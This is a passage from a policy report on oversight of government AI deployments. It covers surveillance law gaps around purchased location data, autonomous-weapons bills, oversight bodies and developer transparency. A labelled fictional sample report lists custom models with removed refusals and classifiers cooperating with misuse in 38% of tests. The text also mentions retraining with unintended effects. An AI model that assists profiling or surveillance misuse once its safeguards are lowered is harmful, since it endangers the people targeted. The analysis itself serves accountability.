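Officials can also stretch a statute without openly defying it. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) introduces a brief by the two civil-liberties groups in support of Anthropic. The groups describe how the government used a law covering records "relevant" to an investigation to collect data on almost every domestic phone call for nearly a decade, with a special court's secret approval. Congress ended the programme within two years of its exposure in 2013 by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The episode supports both sides, because Congress corrected the abuse but did so only after an illegal leak revealed it.

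The 2008 law, known as Section 702, lets agencies target foreigners abroad without individual court orders. In March 2026, the ACLU and CDT said the agencies had nearly 300,000 targets and collected hundreds of millions of communications a year, including those of Americans in touch with the targets. Analysts could search the collected communications for Americans' messages without a warrant.

Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, governs much of the spying, mainly abroad, that FISA doesn't cover. This spying happens without court approval. According to news reports from 2013 and 2014, the NSA was gathering nearly five billion phone-location records and almost 200 million text messages a day, including some belonging to Americans.

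The order fails the test more completely than its text suggests. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse revealed part of a secret Justice Department opinion, which held that a president who departs from an executive order has "modified or waived it" rather than violated it. Under this opinion, the president would not have to publish the change. OpenAI's Pentagon contract lists this order among the rules the department must follow.

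### The purchased-data gap, step by step

1. A phone app records where its user goes. X-Mode, a data company, paid developers to embed its code in their apps, which included a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps.
2. A broker combines data from many apps and sells it. X-Mode's customers included the US military.
3. An agency buys the data without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that investigators generally need a warrant to demand seven days of a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers this ruling "narrow" and thinks it doesn't cover purchases. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what phone and internet companies may hand over, but it doesn't cover brokers.
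4. Analysts search the data. The Defense Intelligence Agency has kept US phone locations in a separate database, which its staff could search with only internal approval. One commercial tool, Locate X, lets a user draw a shape on a map, see every tracked phone inside it, and follow one of them elsewhere.
5. The agency works out who owns the phones and adds other records. Several parts of the Pentagon have also bought internet traffic records that can reveal which websites people visit.

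No judge has to approve any step. Under a Pentagon manual, information that anyone can buy is "publicly available", and staff may collect it about Americans if they reasonably believe a departmental function requires it.

The data often comes without names, but a few locations can identify a phone. Suppose a city has a million phones, spread evenly over 5,000 residential blocks and 1,000 workplaces. Knowing where a phone spends the night narrows the candidates to 200. The chance that none of the other 199 goes to the same workplace is 0.999^199, or about 82%. The real figure would be lower because neighbours sometimes share an employer, but a regular visit to a church or clinic would identify many of the remaining phones.

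Someone still has to search property records, staff directories and social media for each phone owner's name. If this takes an analyst 20 minutes per phone, identifying owners across the whole city would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for 167 people. A model that can read all these sources removes most of that labour, and the agency needs no new legal power to use such a model.

The model will also misidentify people. If 18% of the phones share both a home block and a workplace, 180,000 matches will be uncertain. Similar mistakes with AI face recognition have already led police in the United States to wrongly arrest at least 12 people, according to the ACLU and CDT.

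The government can arrest people and an advertiser can't, which is a reason to require a warrant only from the government, though defenders of these purchases can fairly object that advertisers and foreign spies can buy the same data. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has acknowledged that commercial data increases the government's power and that officials could misuse it to pry into private lives.

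Congress could close the gap with an ordinary statute. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The bill never became law. Until Congress acts, a developer's ban on profiling citizens from purchased data forbids something that American law mostly allows.

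### What Congress was considering in 2026

Democrats introduced several bills in June 2026. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would set requirements for human judgment in autonomous weapons, and Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would add design and safety requirements. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

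The proposal that got furthest is part of the annual defence authorisation bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. Its AI provisions largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), they would:

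- ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon
- turn the existing review of autonomous weapons into law
- require operators to be able to supervise a weapon and shut it down
- make the Pentagon keep records of how a weapon selected its targets
- create a central store of reports on failures and near misses.

These would be improvements, because a secretary can't rewrite a statute and investigators could use the records. But the bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and one of its standards is compliance with the department's own policy, which the department can change. The office that would check whether the weapons work faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

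NOTUS reports that the bill would ban the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association finds the bill's protections less specific than those in rival Democratic proposals, so it is unclear whether the ban would stop the Pentagon from buying a whole city's location data and sorting it afterwards.

The bill stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats blocked debate on it on 14 July to protest the Iran war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The vote was 50 to 46, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), and the bill needed 60. In mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate version had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important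 Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

The Pentagon plans to bring the military's drone programmes together under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin initial operations by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a full command needs Congress's authorisation. But according to the memo, dated 30 November, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act. Much of the command may therefore be in place before legislators can attach conditions to it.

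### How Britain handles bulk data

British law closes part of the purchased-data gap. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ need a warrant to keep or examine a "bulk personal dataset", a collection of data mostly about people of no intelligence interest. This applies even if they bought the dataset. A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must normally approve it first.

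Parliament loosened the rule in 2024 for data in which people have a "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy. Once a commissioner has approved a category of such data, an agency can add datasets to it without asking again. The warrant requirement also doesn't cover the police or the armed forces.

A good statute also doesn't guarantee that agencies will obey it. In 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints about British intelligence agencies ruled that MI5 had held surveillance data unlawfully for years. Its failings dated back to 2014, but the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office learned of them only in 2019.

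Britain does better than the United States on the test for bulk data. A minister can't waive the warrant, and a prime minister generally can't dismiss a commissioner without votes in both houses of Parliament. A prime minister with an obedient majority could still change the law, since Britain has no constitution that overrides ordinary statutes. But the change would take time and happen in public, whereas an American president can alter an executive order in secret.

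### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

In November 2026, after more than a decade of talks in Geneva, governments at the UN decided to draft international rules for autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules, so the result may be weaker than a treaty.

No single president or legislature could rewrite a treaty, which is an advantage over every American rule in the table. But a country can withdraw from a treaty. These talks also take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so one state can block a strong text. The convention excludes riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. Unless the new rules go further, a government that sent autonomous drones against demonstrators at home might not break them.

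### When a developer could drop its own limit

Developers can also drop their own limits. Google's leaders abandoned its pledge on weapons and surveillance as easily as Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum, and a chief executive who wanted a president's favour could do the same. The best argument for having both government rules and developers' limits is that an abusive official would have to overcome two institutions run by different people. This protection is weaker when the government can ruin the company, but it is still stronger than either limit alone.

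A developer accused of usurping lawmakers' role could agree to drop a ban once the law imposes an equivalent one. The contract would name the conditions: a statute forbids the use, an independent judge must approve any exception in advance, and somebody outside the executive can find out about breaches. A ban on searching bulk datasets without a judge's approval could probably lapse in a contract with MI5, at least for the more sensitive data. It would have to stay in a contract with the Pentagon, because no American statute requires a judge's approval to search data the department has bought.

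## Reporting on government deployments and outside oversight

A developer can safely drop a ban and rely on a law instead only if someone outside the executive would find out when an agency broke that law. For a classified deployment, outsiders need enough published information to know where to look, and an overseer who has the clearance to look there and can't easily be removed for doing so.

### What a developer could disclose

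Outsiders mostly need to know what an agency is allowed to do with a model, which is much less sensitive than what the agency is doing with it on a particular day.

Many of the customers are already publicly known. The Pentagon, for example, announced its eight suppliers for classified networks. An intelligence agency may have good reason to hide a contract, but the developer could still publish how many such customers it has and whether they operate domestically or abroad.

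Exceptions to the usage policy are also fairly safe to publish. When Anthropic announced its first exception in 2024, it described the kind of work it would allow without naming any target or operation.

Developers need to take more care when reporting removed safeguards. A developer can disclose that it trained a model to refuse fewer requests about weapons without revealing the prompts that now work. It should also publish how often the model cooperated with misuse in tests, because retraining can have wider effects than the developer intended, as it did with Claude Gov.

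The developer could report the number and type of breaches after a six-month delay, to avoid exposing a current operation. It also has to say how many deployments it was able to inspect. Otherwise, "no breaches found" could mean either that every customer complied or that nobody checked.

Finally, the developer could say who reviewed its government deployments, who chose the reviewer, and whether the reviewer was free to publish criticism.

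### A sample report

The report below is fictional. Example AI doesn't exist, and every figure is invented.

**Example AI: government deployments, January to June 2027**

| Line | Entry | What it would let a reader detect |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 14 agencies: 11 named, including the interior ministry, and 3 unnamed foreign-intelligence agencies | A shift in sales from health and tax offices to police and spies |
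| Route | 9 direct contracts, 5 through contractors | Customers the developer hardly deals with |
| Usage-policy exceptions | Foreign intelligence analysis (3 agencies); tracking people without consent (interior ministry, new) | A domestic agency gaining powers meant for foreign intelligence |
| Safeguards removed | Fewer trained refusals in 2 custom models; classifiers off for 4 agencies | An exception for one task turning into a general one |
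| Cooperation with misuse in tests | Public model 4%, custom models 38% | Retraining that went further than the exceptions require |
| Deployments the developer can inspect | 5 of 14, not including the interior ministry's | Whether a low number of breaches means anything |
| Breaches found | 3, at 2 agencies | A customer that keeps breaking its terms |
| Response | 2 warnings, 1 ten-day suspension | Whether the developer enforces its terms |
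| Questions to customers about use | 6 asked, 4 answered | An agency that has stopped cooperating |
| Outside review | 1 cleared reviewer, 2 deployments, no limit on unclassified criticism | Whether anyone independent has looked |
| Withheld | 2 entries, with the full text sent to the legislature's intelligence committee | Growing secrecy, and who can read the rest |

The lines are more useful when read together. Example AI found three breaches in the five deployments it could inspect. At the same rate, the other nine would have had about five more undetected breaches. This estimate is crude because secret customers may behave better or worse than the rest, but without it a reader could take three as the total.

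The interior ministry's entries should also worry a reader, because the ministry has new permission to track people on a network that the developer can't inspect. A journalist would know which minister to question, even though the report doesn't describe any searches. The report can't reveal whether an agency is lying to the developer or using a broad permission for a bad purpose.

### What companies and agencies publish now

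Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on government requests for their users' data. These reports contain almost nothing about the government as a customer.

Federal agencies publish inventories of their own AI uses, and the combined list for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries. But the White House budget office's rules exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from publishing individual uses, so the lists have the least information about the agencies where the danger is greatest. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small watchdog for counterterrorism programmes, isn't exempt. Its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the board used no AI of the kind the rules cover.

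Phone and internet companies' reports on surveillance orders are the closest precedent for reporting on secret government work. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, Google, Microsoft and others asked the surveillance court for permission to publish how many national-security orders they received. The government agreed in January 2014 to let them publish the numbers in broad bands, and Congress put similar rules into law the next year. A company may report in bands of 1,000 if it separates the types of order, or in bands of 100 if it publishes one combined total a year. Twitter sued for the right to give exact figures and lost.

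Such wide bands would be useless for AI contracts, because Example AI, with 14 customers, and a rival with none would both report "0 to 99". Bands of five would show growth while still hiding the exact number of intelligence customers.

The companies' reports established that a company can publish totals without ruining secret investigations, but it is hard to show that they changed how agencies behaved. The government's own statistics have been more revealing. The FBI searched communications collected under Section 702 for Americans' information more than 57,000 times in 2023, 5,518 times in 2024 and 7,413 times in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Congress tightened the FBI's rules in 2024, so publication alone probably didn't cause the fall, but the figures let outsiders see the sharp drop and the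 later rise of about a third.

The totals don't show whether the searches were justified. The Oversight Board's staff worried that the FBI was now searching too little and might miss threats, while civil-liberties groups dismissed the staff's report. In similar statistics for AI, agencies should count the people searched rather than the questions asked, because an analyst who asks a model one question may set off searches on thousands of people.

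### Who can inspect a classified deployment

| US overseer | Can it see a classified AI deployment? | How the executive can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Yes in principle, through briefings and subpoenas | By withholding information; it can't dismiss members |
| Inspectors general | Yes, within their own agencies | The president can dismiss them, and some agency heads can block audits |
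| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Sometimes at the Pentagon, rarely in core intelligence work | Intelligence agencies decide what it sees, and the president nominates its head |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Yes, for counterterrorism | The president dismissed most of its members |
| Surveillance court | Only what the government shows it | By using powers that the court doesn't supervise |
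| Evaluators with clearance | Only what the developer or agency shows them | By cancelling their clearance or access |

The congressional intelligence committees have the best legal position for oversight. The law requires the executive to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and Congress controls the budget. But the committees depend on agencies to tell them what to ask about, and members of the president's party may not want to ask. Agencies can also resist oversight. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA officers had improperly accessed computer files that Senate staff were using to investigate the agency's interrogation programme.

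That finding also shows how useful an inspector general can be. These officials work inside an agency and have broad access to its records, so they could read a model's logs without the developer's help. But the defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing sensitive operations or intelligence matters, as long as Congress is told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The president chooses the replacements, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations* (2026) lists several candidates for a hearing on 19 November.

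### Auditors who need permission

The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, can examine much of the Pentagon's ordinary spending on AI but has far less access to intelligence work. In the U.S. Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States* (2021), Congress left the rules for that access to the Director of National Intelligence, who can amend them after consulting the GAO's head.

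The resulting directive, ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), tells agencies to cooperate "to the fullest extent possible" and to justify refusals in writing, but each agency's head decides what to hand over. Under the directive, agencies should generally withhold from GAO audits any information on core intelligence work, including "intelligence analyses and analytical techniques", and must never provide information on sources, methods or covert action. A language model that sorts intercepted messages almost certainly counts as an analytical technique. McClanahan (2024) told a House subcommittee that the directive was "severely restrictive".

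The GAO can't go to court to obtain intelligence information, because the law doesn't let it compel agencies to disclose it, as FAS's *DoD Should Not “Categorically” Deny GAO Access to Intelligence* (2009) explains. About 1,000 of its analysts held top-secret clearances in 2008, so clearance isn't the main obstacle. In practice, the GAO can audit more administrative subjects, such as whether secure rooms are accessible to employees with disabilities. That audit found that the intelligence agencies' database of those rooms was incomplete, according to Government Executive's *Intelligence agencies need to make SCIFs more accessible for employees with disabilities* (2024). The GAO might also be able to audit which agencies have bought AI models and on what terms.

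The president nominates the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for a 15-year term but can't dismiss them. Trump has chosen Eric Ueland, the deputy director of the White House budget office. A Senate aide said the nomination had bypassed the bipartisan process that gives Congress a say (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*). Ueland told senators he wasn't a plant and promised to oversee the administration he had helped run (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*). The watchdog group POGO fears for the office's independence throughout his term (POGO, 2026, *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland’s Nomination as GAO Head*).

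### A board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is supposed to have five members and needs three to conduct official business. It has one, Beth Williams, a Republican who served in the Justice Department in Trump's first term. The administration removed the three Democrats in January 2025.

Two of the dismissed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A judge ruled their dismissals illegal in May 2025, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), but the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that ruling on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). PCLOB's *Board Members* page lists both men as current members, but the news on its *Events and Press* page names only Williams.

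The appeal then waited for a Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026 the court ruled 6–3 that the president could dismiss a commissioner without cause, overturning a 1935 precedent, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the appeals court to protect the Board. If the judges apply the June ruling to the Board, any member who criticises a surveillance programme will risk dismissal.

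The Board's staff can still publish reports under rules that the full Board adopted in October 2024. A 2026 report criticised the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats as lacking "rigor and clarity". But the Board's remit is counterterrorism, so an agency that used a model to profile opposition politicians in the name of fighting foreign influence could argue that the Board had no authority to review that use.

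### Judges and outside evaluators

The surveillance court approves wiretaps and reviews the rules for searching Section 702 data, so its judges could ask how a model runs those searches. The president can't dismiss them, so the court is harder to disable than the Board or an inspector general. But the judges usually hear only from the government and have no role when an agency searches data it has bought. Civil-liberties groups argued in a Supreme Court brief that the chance to challenge surveillance in this court is "illusory" in practice, according to TechFreedom's *SCOTUS Should Curb Use of State Secrets Privilege in Surveillance Lawsuits*.

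Technical evaluators with clearance could test the actual model an agency uses, which judges and auditors can't do. They could run the fictional journalist-sources test on a ministry's custom version, for example. But the executive grants clearances and can revoke them. In 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence whistleblowers. An evaluator chosen by a congressional committee would still need a clearance, but its contract and pay would not depend on the agency it was testing.

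### Proposals for more disclosure

In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that the law require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. The report would cover "all models the developer serves externally", which appears to include models for government customers, even on classified networks. This wording is clearer than the "publicly deployed" test in Anthropic's own safety framework. But the report would address only four priority risks, and abuse by a government isn't one of them. A developer could assess a custom government model against all four without mentioning that an interior ministry was using it to find journalists' sources.

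The proposal also requires system cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results. A developer would have to publish one if it released a model for "general access" whose safeguards against the same four risks were much weaker than those of a comparable earlier model. A version retrained to refuse less would be exempt if it wasn't for general access or if the weakened safeguards addressed other risks. The duty would cover many classified models if it were extended to models for any outside customer and to safeguards against misuse by officials.

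Independent evaluators would see unredacted reports and have access to the developer's most capable models, but they would have no right to see a customer's logs or access its network. Developers must report incidents to a regulator, including stolen weights and models that escape control, but they do not have to report a customer's breach of the developer's usage policy.

Under a related clause, anyone with special access to a model whose safeguards the developer has reduced or removed would have to protect it well. This might apply to an army, but it would only require the army to protect the model from other people.

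Proposals from civil-liberties groups address classified work more directly, though they aren't specifically about AI. In a letter, a coalition including the Brennan Center (2025) asked Congress to step up its own oversight and protect the Board from interference. The June ruling may make it harder to protect the Board by statute. If so, Congress would do better to give new powers to an office of its own, such as the GAO, whose head a president can't dismiss. It could start by replacing the directive on access with a law that lets the GAO audit AI contracts at every intelligence agency.

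Forethought calls for other branches of the state to strengthen their oversight of government use, whether or not that use is secret. The Senate's defence bill would also cover classified systems, requiring the Pentagon to record how weapons selected their targets. The public would not learn from either proposal which exceptions a developer had granted. OpenAI has offered to help national-security oversight bodies use AI, which could make them faster but would give them no new rights of access.

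### Protecting people who report abuse

On a network that the developer can't inspect, the first person to notice an abuse will probably be an analyst or a contractor's engineer.

Company staff have some whistleblower protection. California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, but its definition of catastrophic risk would exclude most political abuses. A federal statute is more useful here because it protects defence contractors' employees who report an "abuse of authority" relating to a Pentagon contract to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials. It doesn't protect those who go to a newspaper, and intelligence agencies have separate rules. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would add protection for AI company staff who report broader dangers to public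 safety or national security.

Anthropic's framework would require anonymous internal reporting channels and prohibit contracts that stop people from reporting in good faith. Staff could report to a regulator, "federal authorities, or other appropriate recipients". Because the abuser could be a federal authority, the law should name the congressional intelligence committees among those recipients.

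Intelligence officers can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who assesses it before the agency passes it to Congress. In 2019, an officer used this process to complain about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting intelligence director withheld it for weeks before Congress received it. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. The definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about policy, so an officer's objection to a legal search of purchased location data might not be protected.

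Other protections are weakening. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports that, the day after its June ruling, the Supreme Court declined to review the dismissal of a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears many federal employees' retaliation claims. Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row* reports that the government is contesting a decision that lets fired intelligence officers appeal their dismissals, though that case concerns diversity work, not whistleblowing. The administration also plans a nondisclosure agreement for the whole federal workforce, which two House Democrats have introduced a bill to block. Courts rarely second-guess a decision to revoke a security clearance, which an analyst needs to do the job.

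A developer can't change these laws, but it can write a reporting route into its contract. The customer would agree not to punish anyone who reported a suspected breach to a named inspector general or committee, and cleared company staff would know in advance whom to contact.

### Whether reporting would do more harm than good

Officials worry that disclosure helps adversaries. In the dispute over surveillance orders, the government argued that a spy could use exact figures to work out which services it was watching, and the courts accepted that concern as serious. A spy who learns that one email provider receives no orders can switch to it, but can't choose which model an analyst uses to read intercepted mail, so a list of AI suppliers would help the spy much less. Details of a particular system are more dangerous to disclose, because an adversary who knows which model selects targets can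 practise deceiving it. Those details should go to cleared reviewers, while the public gets totals and general permissions.

Secret review can also become a formality that makes abuse look respectable. For years, a secret court approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. LeBlanc and Felten argued in their *Complaint* (2025) that overseers can't give Congress candid advice if they could be fired for criticising the executive. But overseers with access have also exposed abuses. Nextgov credits the Oversight Board with a major role in exposing Section 702 violations, and the FBI has admitted improperly searching for people arrested during the racial-justice protests of 2020. A reader can judge a reviewer by whether it chooses its own subjects and whether it has ever published an unwelcome finding. If a reviewer has done neither, a developer should not advertise its review as a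 safeguard.

For a company, the most serious objection to reporting is the risk of retaliation. Emil Michael cited Anthropic's statements to the press as a reason to consider it a security risk, so a developer that voluntarily reported the Pentagon's breaches in public could expect retaliation too. Anthropic's proposed framework would stop the AI regulator from disadvantaging a developer for unrelated reasons, but it wouldn't stop a military from cancelling a contract.

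A law requiring every supplier to report would help, because no company would then be choosing to embarrass its customer. Banks already have to report suspicious transactions, and a client can't avoid this by moving to a less scrupulous bank in the same country. Until Congress passes such a law, developers could agree on a common reporting form that starts with the least provocative items, such as the number of customers, the exceptions granted and the share of deployments they can inspect. They could report breaches confidentially to the intelligence committees. Negotiating these terms before signing a contract also gives a developer early warning, since a customer that won't let it publish even the number of exceptions is unlikely to tolerate a report of a breach.
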